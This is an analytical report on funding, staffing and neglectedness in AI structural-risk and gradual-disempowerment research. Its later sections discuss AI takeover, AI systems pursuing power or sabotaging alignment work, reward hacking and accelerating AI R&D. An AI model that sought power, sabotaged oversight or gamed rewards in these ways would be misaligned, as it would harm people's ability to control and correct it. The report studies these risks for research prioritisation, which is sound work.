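- **AI systems in the wild** (11 questions) is about how AI changes the people and institutions that use it, and how to govern AI agents.
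- **AI-driven R&D** (6 questions) is mostly about AI systems that help to build their successors, and how people could keep control of that process.

About a dozen of the 35 questions are directly about structural risk, though the exact number is a matter of judgement. One clear case is the question of what happens if AI takes over the work of paralegals, junior analysts and other beginners. Each firm saves money by not hiring them, but if every firm does so, nobody gains the experience to become a senior lawyer or analyst. A single firm that kept hiring beginners would hardly change the result. Another clear case is whether AI companies and governments could slow the spread of AI in a particular industry, much as central banks use interest rates to slow inflation. This question is about competitive delegation, because slowing the spread might relieve the pressure on firms to hand over decisions.

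The agenda also asks whether people lose their critical thinking by deferring to AI, whether a population that consults the same few models starts to think alike, and whether workers can keep their power. It does not cover whether governments will keep listening to citizens whose taxes and labour they no longer need, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the answer. The institute's work on AI and the rule of law, led by Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, may come closer to addressing that question.

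The institute's data may be more useful to other researchers than its findings. Anthropic has promised to release more detailed figures, more often, from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. It will also run a monthly survey on how people think AI is affecting their jobs, and publish more about how much AI has sped up its own work. Outside researchers can apply for a four-month paid fellowship to work on one of the institute's research questions.

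Anthropic developed the institute's agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose task is to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit, and it expects the trust to draw on the research. This gives the institute a clearer way to influence decisions than most academic groups have, though only at one company.

### Money paid, promised and planned

Funding announcements often combine money that researchers have received with money that funders only intend to give, and the largest sums in this field are mostly planned.

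Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Technical AI safety is mostly research on the AI systems themselves, so little of this money probably paid for work on institutions.

The letter, from March 2026, warned that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not grow dramatically this year because staff were putting time into creating new organisations. By May, its staff expected to direct around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the recruitment post in which they gave that figure, explained that money often sits unspent for another year because too few people can assess proposals. The $1 billion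 forecast therefore depends partly on hiring.

A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for another funder found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each absorb $10 million. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some groups want to diversify their funders, others fall below Coefficient Giving's standard at the margin, and others are awaiting review. The new hires, the staff member added, would spend much of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. Someone with a good idea about structural risk may now interest Coefficient Giving more by offering to found an organisation than by submitting a modest research proposal.

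Structural risk research is a borderline fit for Coefficient Giving's AI governance funding, which excluded proposals unlikely to matter much for global catastrophic risks. A researcher could argue that work on gradual disempowerment qualifies, but a study of how AI affects bargaining between firms and workers might not. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a separate call for research and policy work on people's health and economic prospects (Mousa, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, 2026). Grants ranged from under $100,000 to over $1 million (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). One example project would help emerging economies withstand disruption to their labour markets (Technion, *Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

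Coefficient Giving has also lost some of the people best placed to judge this work. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who all worked on broad questions about AI's future, left in 2025, and Davidson is now at Forethought. In a letter, the chief executive welcomed the wider choice of places for such researchers to work, but also described a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money, and a growing need for staff who can bridge it. Research on structural risk is mostly theoretical, so it is especially likely to produce good papers that don't lead to such plans.

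The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has given more direct support. It organises grant rounds, mainly on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, in which a panel of recommenders estimates how useful more money would be to each applicant. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. At the time of the announcement, applicants had received $6.15 million, $18.47 million was awaiting payment, and $9.71 million depended on recipients raising matching donations elsewhere.

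ACS was to receive $706,000, of which $306,000 was a matching pledge. If spent only on salaries, the full amount would pay two to eight ACS researchers for a year. Forethought was to receive $103,000, and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center $1.02 million, though the centre's work goes far beyond structural risk.

SFF ran a special "Freedom Track" on how to avoid concentrations of authority, and its three recommenders accounted for $689,000 of the $706,000 grant to ACS. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, had praised *Gradual Disempowerment* in a post that February. The six recommenders on the main panel accounted for the other $17,000. ACS might have received very little if SFF had chosen different people for the Freedom Track.

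The same round included a recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and a Tarbell fellow later wrote the CBS News article on gradual disempowerment. In 2025 one donor was supporting both a leading research group and the organisation that later helped publicise the group's idea.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including special rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The Freedom Track's planned budget was $2 million to $4 million. Individuals can apply only through a charity or other organisation that agrees to receive the money for them.

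Several other funders support work on structural questions under different names. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 60 organisations the fund supported that year, some of which investigate the market power of large technology companies. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can keep some influence over AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, also makes grants, but its recent projects are mainly public campaigns and an index of AI companies' safety practices.

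Governments pay for some of the work too. Britain funds the AI Security Institute and ARIA. *Gradual Disempowerment* had one author who worked at ARIA and several others at universities that depend partly on public money.

Anthropic has made the largest single pledge for research on AI's social effects. In July 2026, *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) committed $200 million to outside research on how society can prepare for the economic impact of AI. It invited proposals but named no recipients. Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, which would mean between 7 and 40 projects. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million, partly because its staff learned from an earlier programme that they could not manage many small grants. The whole SFF grant to ACS would have been below that minimum. Individuals cannot apply on their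 own behalf.

The fund has five areas:

1. *AI in the workplace.* Researchers could randomly assign firms or teams different ways of introducing AI, and compare plans that workers helped to design with plans imposed by managers.
2. *Changing jobs.* Projects would test retraining, apprenticeships and help with moving. One proposal is a "fire drill" in which a US state rapidly expands a programme to see whether it still works at scale.
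3. *Income support.* Pilots could test unemployment insurance that lasts longer when AI displaces a whole occupation, or a long-term unconditional income high enough to live on.
4. *Worker stakes in AI-driven growth.* Trials could give people investment accounts, shares or dividends before any disruption, and compare ways of paying for them, including a tax on the use of AI.
5. *Public investment.* Pilots could fund jobs in areas such as teaching, community health and the arts, or guarantee work to people whom AI has displaced.

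Most of this is about protecting people's income, so it addresses what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment better than the relative kind, in which people may be rich but have little say. There are two exceptions. The workplace experiments could measure whether workers who help design an AI system keep more control over their jobs afterwards. The income pilots would track civic participation, which could help show whether people who live on state payments stay politically active. But the participants would still live in a state that depends on other people's taxes and labour, so a pilot couldn't show whether a government that no longer needed anyone's work would listen to them.

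### When an AI company pays

Anthropic can see how people use its models and can watch its own staff adopt them before the public does. Outside researchers cannot easily get this information, and an economist relying on official statistics may not see the same changes for many months. Research on structural risk has suffered from a lack of data, so access to this information is a strong reason to cooperate with the company.

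But Anthropic earns more when more firms adopt its products, so it has a commercial reason to prefer findings that society can adapt to rapid automation over findings that automation should slow down. This could influence research even if nobody falsifies a result, because the company chooses which questions to fund and which data to release, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid criticising it. Its fund will partly test proposals from Anthropic's own Economic Policy Framework, published in June. None of the five areas is about limiting AI's spread; all are about preparing for it or softening its effects.

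Some evidence points the other way. The fund invites research on new taxes on AI, which Anthropic might have to pay, and the institute's agenda includes questions about slowing the adoption of AI and the pace of AI research. But a company risks little by including a question. A better test will be whether Anthropic publishes results that could reduce its sales.

The conflict of interest is a bigger problem for the usage data than for the fund. If a university runs a randomised trial, registers its outcomes in advance and keeps the right to publish, Anthropic has helped choose the question but has little power over the answer. With usage data, it controls both, because outsiders cannot check what it has left out. Researchers who use the data should ask for access to the records an independent team would need to repeat the analysis.

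Other funders have interests and connections too. 80,000 Hours recommends Coefficient Giving as a place to work on gradual disempowerment, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. When Forethought launched, a reader asked why it had not named the two wealthy donors behind it. People also move between these organisations. Carlsmith went from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, and Duvenaud once led a team at Anthropic that tested the alignment of its models. Money from a charitable foundation reduces the commercial conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the field independent of the companies it studies.

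An independent funder can therefore add the most by covering what Anthropic's fund does not. This includes small grants, researchers without the backing of a large institution, and questions that an AI company has little reason to pursue, such as how to limit its own market power.

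## Estimating how neglected the problem is

Neglectedness only means something in comparison with other problems. An estimate takes four steps:

1. Fix the boundary of the problem by deciding which questions someone must be working on to count.
2. Count the people inside the boundary, in FTEs, and the money that pays for them.
3. Correct for part-time relevance. Twenty people who give the problem a quarter of their time make 5 FTEs.
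4. Convert the total into the value of one more person.

The last step needs an assumption about how progress depends on effort, usually that returns are logarithmic. This means each doubling of a field's size produces the same amount of progress, so growing from 10 people to 20 does as much good as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. The reasoning is that researchers take the most promising questions first and leave less for those who come later.

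Let S be the scale of a problem, T its tractability and R the resources already devoted to it. If returns are logarithmic, the total value achieved is S × T × ln R, and one more unit of resources adds about S × T ÷ R. If two problems have the same scale and tractability, the relative value of an extra unit depends only on the resources each already has. Michael Dickens, who reviewed work on AI risk for Rethink Priorities, uses the same rule when he reasons that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the amount invested.

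The rule is least reliable for very small fields. As R approaches zero, the formula implies that the next researcher's value grows without limit, which cannot be right. A new field may have increasing returns for a while, because a handful of researchers with nobody else to check their work or share data with them may achieve less per person than fifty would.

### How many people work on AI safety

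The natural comparison is with AI safety as a whole, whose workforce several people have tried to estimate. Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time equivalents to 400. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) put the total at about 1,100, with around 600 in technical research at 67 organisations and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy at 49 organisations. It estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year and the non-technical one by about 30%.

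Readers who knew the organisations corrected several of McAleese's guesses at their size. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, where McAleese had 30. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with McAleese's 10, and added that many academics do safety research without calling it that. But a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on questions specific to governing transformative AI. The non-technical list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, whose Societal Impacts team does some of the work closest to structural risk.

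Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were much higher than the ones published in 2022, and inferred that the current total was probably too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 model assumes that it always had its present size. The shortfall is therefore probably smaller than the reader inferred. The 2025 assumption also makes the field look too large in its early years, and its growth since then too slow.

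Errors of this kind matter less in comparisons between two fields. If McAleese missed half the people in both, the ratio between them would stay the same. Errors about which work counts as part of a field distort the comparison much more.

Nobody appears to have published a full recount for 2026. Extrapolating from McAleese's growth rates would give roughly 730 technical and 650 non-technical FTEs by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster but had not published them. From knowing the organisations, Todd was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, though not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment alone. He thought many other major AI risks received less attention.

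The gap between 600 and "thousands" is probably due in large part to differences in what counts as safety work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on a single approach, training a model repeatedly until its outputs improve. That figure includes the teams at AI companies that turn a raw model into a usable product. McAleese counts only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

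### Counting the people who work on structural risk

Lists of AI safety work often leave structural risk out. Arb Research covers technical work that aims to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and deliberately ignores policy, strategy and "resilience and indirect risk". Some relevant research gets in anyway, under six agendas about groups of AI systems or about whose values AI should serve. Arb Research estimates their sizes as follows:

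| Agenda | What it tries to do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to good human practices instead of fixed goals | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Derive rules for AI from principles that citizens could agree on | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how many AI systems will behave together | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI systems | 10–15 |
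| Aligned to who? | Take account of differing values and cultures | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Apply alignment to institutions, markets and cultures | 5–10 |

*Gradual Disempowerment* appears under "Aligned to who?". The ranges add up to 40–65 FTEs, but that total counts some people more than once because ACS appears under two agendas, and the AI Objectives Institute and Andrew Critch each appear under three. Much of the work on tools also concerns how AI agents cooperate or collude, which people can study without being interested in human influence. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

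Counting staff by organisation gives a lower figure. McAleese put ACS at 5 FTEs, Formation Research at 2 and Forethought at 8, for a total of 15, compared with 600 technical FTEs. If structural risk and misalignment were equally large and equally tractable, one more person would achieve about 40 times as much on structural risk as on misalignment. McAleese's 600 includes ACS and Formation Research, but removing those 7 FTEs hardly changes the ratio.

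The factor of 40 depends heavily on steps 1 and 3. Most of Forethought's researchers study other subjects, so a strict count might include only a quarter of them. The Anthropic Institute's 30 or so staff also belong in the count, at least in part. If they divided their time evenly among the institute's 35 research questions, the dozen or so questions on structural risk would account for about 10 FTEs.

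| What counts as work on structural risk | FTEs | Value of one more person, relative to technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| ACS, Formation Research and a quarter of Forethought | 9 | 67 |
| ACS, Formation Research and all of Forethought | 15 | 40 |
| Those three groups and a third of the Anthropic Institute | 25 | 24 |
| Those three groups and all of the Anthropic Institute | 45 | 13 |
| All four groups and 555 FTEs of labour economics | 600 | 1 |

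The last row is hypothetical, but the advantage would disappear if only 5,550 economists and sociologists around the world gave a tenth of their time to automation. Whether they belong in the count depends on what a newcomer wants to find out. A workable rule is to count other people's work to the extent that it saves the newcomer from doing it. Labour economists already measure whether machines replace workers and what happens to wages, so a newcomer studying those questions joins a large field. Few of them study whether a government stops listening to citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs. That question is much more neglected, though political scientists who study rentier states have done part of the work.

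It therefore makes more sense to estimate neglectedness for a particular question than for structural risk as a whole. An applicant could spend an afternoon listing the published work a proposed project would build on and the people who might do the project anyway. That list would be more informative than the number of staff at ACS.

The factor also applies to an additional FTE, and an additional applicant does not always add one. A funder who pays for a new post adds a person to the field, but a researcher who wins an existing post at ACS adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best candidate would have done. That difference could be large if ACS struggles to find good applicants, and close to nothing if it turns many of them away.

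Someone about to spend years in training should also consider how big the field will be when they finish. If the technical field keeps growing by 21% a year and structural risk research grows by 50% a year from 15 people, the two fields would have about 1,570 and 114 people after five years, and the ratio between them would have fallen from 40 to 14. The 50% is an assumption, but small fields can easily grow that fast, since one new team of 8 is enough to grow a field of 15 by half.

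### The claim that resilience is neglected

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly that society should rely on many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to change, "the most neglected component today".

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the inertia of organisations. Many AI executives focus on the technology and neglect the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people defend existing institutions and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues find too little thinking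 from people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously and ask how institutions should change. In medicine, for example, such people would accept that clinical trials limit how quickly AI can deliver new drugs, and ask how to make the trials faster.

This judgement is about a shortage of ideas, so a headcount can't prove or refute it. The three researchers also published it to announce a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), which will work in the area they describe as neglected. They acknowledge that other organisations already work there. Their plans to study labour markets and revitalise institutions overlap with research on gradual disempowerment, but they use "resilience" more broadly, to include protection against highly capable models that anyone can obtain. Defences against engineered diseases or cyberattacks could be badly neglected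 even if human influence over institutions is not, or vice versa.

Resilience hardly looks neglected, judging by the money promised. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. The foundation's pledge is about 160 times what Coefficient Giving granted for technical AI safety in 2025.

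Very little of that sum should count as funding for work on structural risk. The pledge also covers health research, and the OpenAI Foundation describes its separate AI resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions", which suggests work on safer software more than on political institutions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports grants of about $41 million in 2025, less than 0.2% of the $25 billion pledged. The foundation has enough assets to increase its grants quickly, so a funder deciding what to support in 2027 should check again what it has paid out and for what.

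### When a field is small because the problem is hard

A problem can have few researchers because nobody has noticed it, or because capable people looked at it and saw nothing useful to do. If returns are logarithmic, neglectedness raises the estimated value of extra work equally in both cases, so the tractability estimate has to account for the difference.

Dickens identified 77 organisations in his review and concluded that gradual disempowerment, the welfare of digital minds and several other problems were more neglected than misalignment. He wrote that some of them had only one person in the world working on them. But he set them all aside because he thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. He reasoned that if such AI could help solve these problems, there would be little benefit in working on them now, and if its arrival instead fixed society's course, there would be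 little hope of solving them in time.

Dickens did recommend work on how advanced AI will affect animals, partly because it receives so little money. Neglectedness counted in favour of both problems, but he could see things to do about this one, such as persuading AI companies to consider animal welfare when they train their models.

Dickens was "quite uncertain" about this decision and said it deserved more thought than he had given it. He also pointed out that his dilemma leaves out the case where AI arrives slowly enough for early research to help, but soon enough that waiting would be a mistake. He thought this case unlikely because it is so specific. Yet gradual disempowerment is by definition slow, and some of the decisions that shape it, such as how governments raise revenue, will come up whether or not AI transforms the economy by 2030. The case may therefore be more likely for this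 problem than for the others on his list.

A small field would be good evidence of intractability if many people had tried and given up, but there is little sign of that for gradual disempowerment. The name dates only from January 2025, and Douglas had received only seven project plans in response to his offer to comment on them by his last update. 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem lists the possible absence of good solutions as one reason to work on something else, but uncertainty about solutions is to be expected when few people have studied a subject.

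Structural risk is also neglected for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* points out that future people can't vote or buy things, so existing institutions neglect their interests. AI companies pay for a good deal of alignment work because customers want models that follow instructions, but they have no such commercial reason to pay for work on restraining competition.

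A small field can make up for low tractability, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that the technical safety field is 40 times the size of structural risk research, and that doubling it would remove 4% of the danger from misalignment. If structural risks are equally dangerous, doubling the 15 people who work on them would have to remove 0.1% of that danger to do as much good per added person. If we count the whole Anthropic Institute as part of the field, doubling the field would have to remove 0.3%.

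Uncertainty about tractability affects the calculation in the same way. If someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that structural risk is as tractable as technical safety, and that otherwise research on it achieves nothing, the factor of 40 becomes 4 and the factor of 13 becomes 1.3. If the chance is one in fifty, both fall below 1, and the next person would do more good in technical safety.

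## Why many alignment researchers give it low priority

Several prominent alignment researchers have considered gradual disempowerment and decided to keep working on misalignment, for reasons that have little to do with the size of the field. Nobody appears to have surveyed safety researchers on how they rank the problem, so it is hard to say how common each reason is. The arguments for giving it low priority are mostly in blog posts, talks and comments, some of which took only a few hours to write. Opinion is also divided. One commenter on the 2025 paper put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by deceptive AI at about 10% once developers had taken precautions.

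### Aligned AI might let people protect themselves

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, argues that most of the problem would go away if everyone had a loyal AI representative that could compete with other people's. The "intelligence curse" is the related worry that powerful people will stop investing in everyone else once AI does the work. A good representative could invest its owner's savings as skilfully as anyone else's AI could. It could also warn shareholders or voters if they were losing control of their company or state.

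Greenblatt relies on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much. People don't yet know what they will want, so the influence has to be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it.

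Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each group could copy what that AI does. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owners. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI on average, so people would keep 99% of the total.

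Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, only close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail, which amount to conditions it needs. These matter most for structural risk:

- Developers must be able to build AI that is both capable and aligned. Christiano considers this the likeliest point of failure.
- People must not be much easier to threaten or manipulate than their rivals. An AI that needs no food can threaten to release a plague, and people cannot easily copy that threat.
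- People must be able to coordinate about as well as AI systems, which may find it easier to strike bargains if their goals are simple and explicit.
- People must care enough about the future to invest in it. If the AI in the example invests everything and people invest only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of influence rises from 1% to nearly 10%.
- Institutions must not gain an advantage by pursuing goals of their own, such as short-term targets that large organisations are especially good at meeting. Christiano thought institutions were weaker than people in this respect and would probably remain so for some time.

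Even if all these conditions hold, the assumption covers only the total share that people own. People as a whole could keep 99% of all influence while most individuals had none, because a group can copy a strategy only in proportion to the resources it starts with. Someone who lives on wages and owns nothing would have almost nothing to invest once AI did their job, however loyal their representative was.

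Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects economic power to become much more concentrated but doubts that everyone would lose it. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they earn wages, these will probably fall to subsistence level because companies can quickly make more AI, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. People with money would still be the customers for culture, so AI would have to produce films and ideas they wanted.

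Davidson also sees no reason why the few dozen people who lead the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and people who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate. He guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

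Davidson's estimate is low partly because it is the chance that nobody keeps any power. He agrees that market forces and cultural change could disempower most people without anyone planning it, which is close to what many people worried about gradual disempowerment have in mind. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary citizens' influence could accept all his points and still want to work on the problem.

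### The case for institutions as well as loyal AI

Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommended developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Kulveit has since argued that such delegates would help but not be enough, because companies and states would have AI too and could pay for far more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today will probably face better lawyers, but individuals sometimes win because the company's legal team can't be much cleverer than its best member. A person with a cheap AI model might have no such chance against a company with a much stronger one.

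A rule giving everyone equally capable models would not remove a company's advantage over citizens, because the company could run thousands of copies that share information and follow one plan, while the AIs of thousands of citizens would have different and often conflicting instructions. Kulveit concludes that people need both loyal AI and something like a state that is committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

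Christiano notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying its strategy. But a majority usually does this through laws, courts and police that are still accountable to it. The strategy-stealing argument leaves open whether governments would remain accountable to citizens whose work they no longer needed.

Timing is another difficulty. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that while AI is weak, results depend on the user's skill and attention, so corporate lawyers and government departments would beat someone with little spare time. By the time AI is good enough to make up for the difference, that person may already have lost their influence. Another commenter replied that the powerful are not a single group. Parties, companies and officials with different interests would use AI against each other, and some would need allies among the public.

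An AI can also follow its owner's wishes and still leave them worse off, for instance because they would rather not question a cherished belief or think about a distant danger. An AI that overrode such wishes for the owner's own good would be deciding what was good for them instead of representing them.

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. ACS tried having AIs negotiate with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing because it lacked funding for engineering and computing power. A funder who wants to know whether a weak AI representative can protect its owner against a stronger one could start by funding this work.

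### Misalignment might come first

Greenblatt works on misalignment because he thinks it is "pretty likely to disempower all humans". If he is right and this happens within a few years, a slower loss of influence might not have time to occur.

Carlsmith drew a similar boundary in a September 2025 talk at the University of Texas at Austin. He said he was talking about a "recognizably violent, horrible event" in which AI systems seized power, rather than gradual disempowerment. He called such a takeover the version of the alignment problem with the highest stakes. He was choosing a subject for the talk, though, and did not argue that a gradual loss of influence was unlikely.

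The boundary is also less clear than it sounds. Carlsmith included cases in which many AI systems pursue power separately, without a common plan, and people are eventually locked out of power. He compared this to how humans came to dominate chimpanzees, and agreed when an audience member objected that humans had never risen up against chimpanzees in a single event. His scenario differs from Kulveit's mainly in that the AI systems seek power.

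The argument that misalignment is more urgent became stronger in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

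Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the findings may not apply to messier work. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

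Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is more striking than it sounds. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the algorithms, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, progress in algorithms must run about two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

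Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

pace = labour^½ × computing power^½

Making research two to three times faster without extra computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra guesses the true figure is now about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures roughly agree, but one comes from a simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own work, and either could be quite wrong.

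These findings changed some experts' expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the findings do not mean that today's models are about to seize power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

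A high chance of early catastrophe lowers the expected value of work on structural risk. If there is a 50% chance that misaligned AI takes over before people gradually lose influence, work on the gradual loss matters only in the other half of cases, so its expected value halves. That is a large reduction, but it is small compared with the gap in staffing, since structural risk research is estimated to have about a fortieth of the technical field's staff. The stronger worry is that fast progress leaves too little time for the research to be useful.

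### Whether the work can wait

Davidson thinks work on gradual disempowerment can be done later. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may be too late to stop once it is visible, and whoever is behind it will resist. But gradual disempowerment would be slow enough for people to study as it happened, with help from better AI. People would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were losing influence.

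The METR finding weakens this argument, though it also strengthens the case for working on misalignment first. If AI research is accelerating, the period between the first clear signs of disempowerment and a serious loss of influence could be much shorter than the word "gradual" suggests. But METR measured how fast models improve, and ministries, courts and companies might hand over their decisions to AI much more slowly than that.

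Waiting also works only if people can still respond once they understand the problem. Companies and officials who profit from automation could use that time and money to protect their position. Early work is therefore most useful on choices that will be hard to change later, such as whether AI systems can own property. Research that aims only to explain how disempowerment would unfold can more safely wait for better evidence and tools.

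### A mechanism that critics cannot picture

Greenblatt, the critic who could not hold a coherent model of gradual disempowerment in his head, also debated Douglas about AI that complements workers. He could see why making AI more useful early, while it was too weak to be very dangerous, might help against misalignment, but not why a similar boost for workers would help against gradual disempowerment. He thought the pressures Douglas described would be almost as strong even with that boost, as long as AI companies kept much of the control.

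Douglas conceded that such work could make the problem worse in some ways, but he guessed that a solution would require it anyway. He attributed the rest of their disagreement to deeper assumptions. He gave more weight than Greenblatt to AI's effects on society, and he thought it would be easier to influence what form advanced AI eventually takes. Neither persuaded the other. When Greenblatt published his own proposals, he said he had spent about an hour and a half on them and did not plan to reply to comments.

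A commenter on the 2025 paper asked the same question more concretely. The commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since companies today pass most of their surplus to them, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop an economy that built gold statues of AI gods while people starved. The commenter wanted one simple story, plausible at every step, that ended with AI systems in control and not just a few very rich or powerful people. Earlier in the exchange, a coauthor of the paper had said that serious disempowerment could happen without any single safeguard failing completely, and that the first to weaken would probably be the denial of legal rights to AI systems. An AI that could own property could keep what it earned, so Davidson's argument that all income would go to people would no longer hold.

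The most detailed story came from Davidson himself, who wrote it to test his scepticism. In it, about 20 leading AI companies form several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for particular markets. The AI systems are not fully loyal, though they aren't trying to seize power, and the companies that use them most freely make the most money. People adopt beliefs that justify using AI so freely, for instance that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. Most people buy AI that plays down the danger. The minority who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

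Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but it requires AI systems to stay somewhat misaligned for years, which he doubts would happen. Companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so he expects the systems either to become much better aligned or to prove misaligned enough to sabotage the work. The scenario therefore supports the view that mild misalignment is dangerous more than it supports Kulveit's view that alignment is not enough.

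A reply to Davidson's post suggested that the two sides were using "aligned" differently. If an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, society could still go badly wrong. If it carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, gradual disempowerment is ruled out almost by definition. Anyone who says that alignment would solve the problem should say which kind they expect developers to achieve.

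### Feedback on whether the work succeeds

Technical researchers can often find out quickly whether an idea works. One example is reward hacking, in which an AI learns to get a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Christiano expects researchers to be able to reproduce it in experiments and measure whether a remedy works. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* depends on similar feedback. It expects AI capabilities to grow without sudden large jumps relative to the resources that go into them, which would let researchers test a safety method on one generation of models and correct its faults before the next.

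Researchers studying structural risk cannot rerun the automation of an economy under a different tax system to see what changes. ACS warned its job applicants about weak feedback, and a researcher who needs to see results before investing years in a subject has good reason to choose another.

Alignment researchers get the weakest technical feedback on the most important part of their problem, though. Carlsmith argues that the hardest part of alignment is getting AI systems to behave well the first time they have a real opportunity to take over. Developers cannot safely give the systems that opportunity as a test, so they must infer how the systems would behave from what they do in less dangerous situations. Researchers on alignment and structural risk both have to extrapolate from small cases, although alignment researchers have far more of them.

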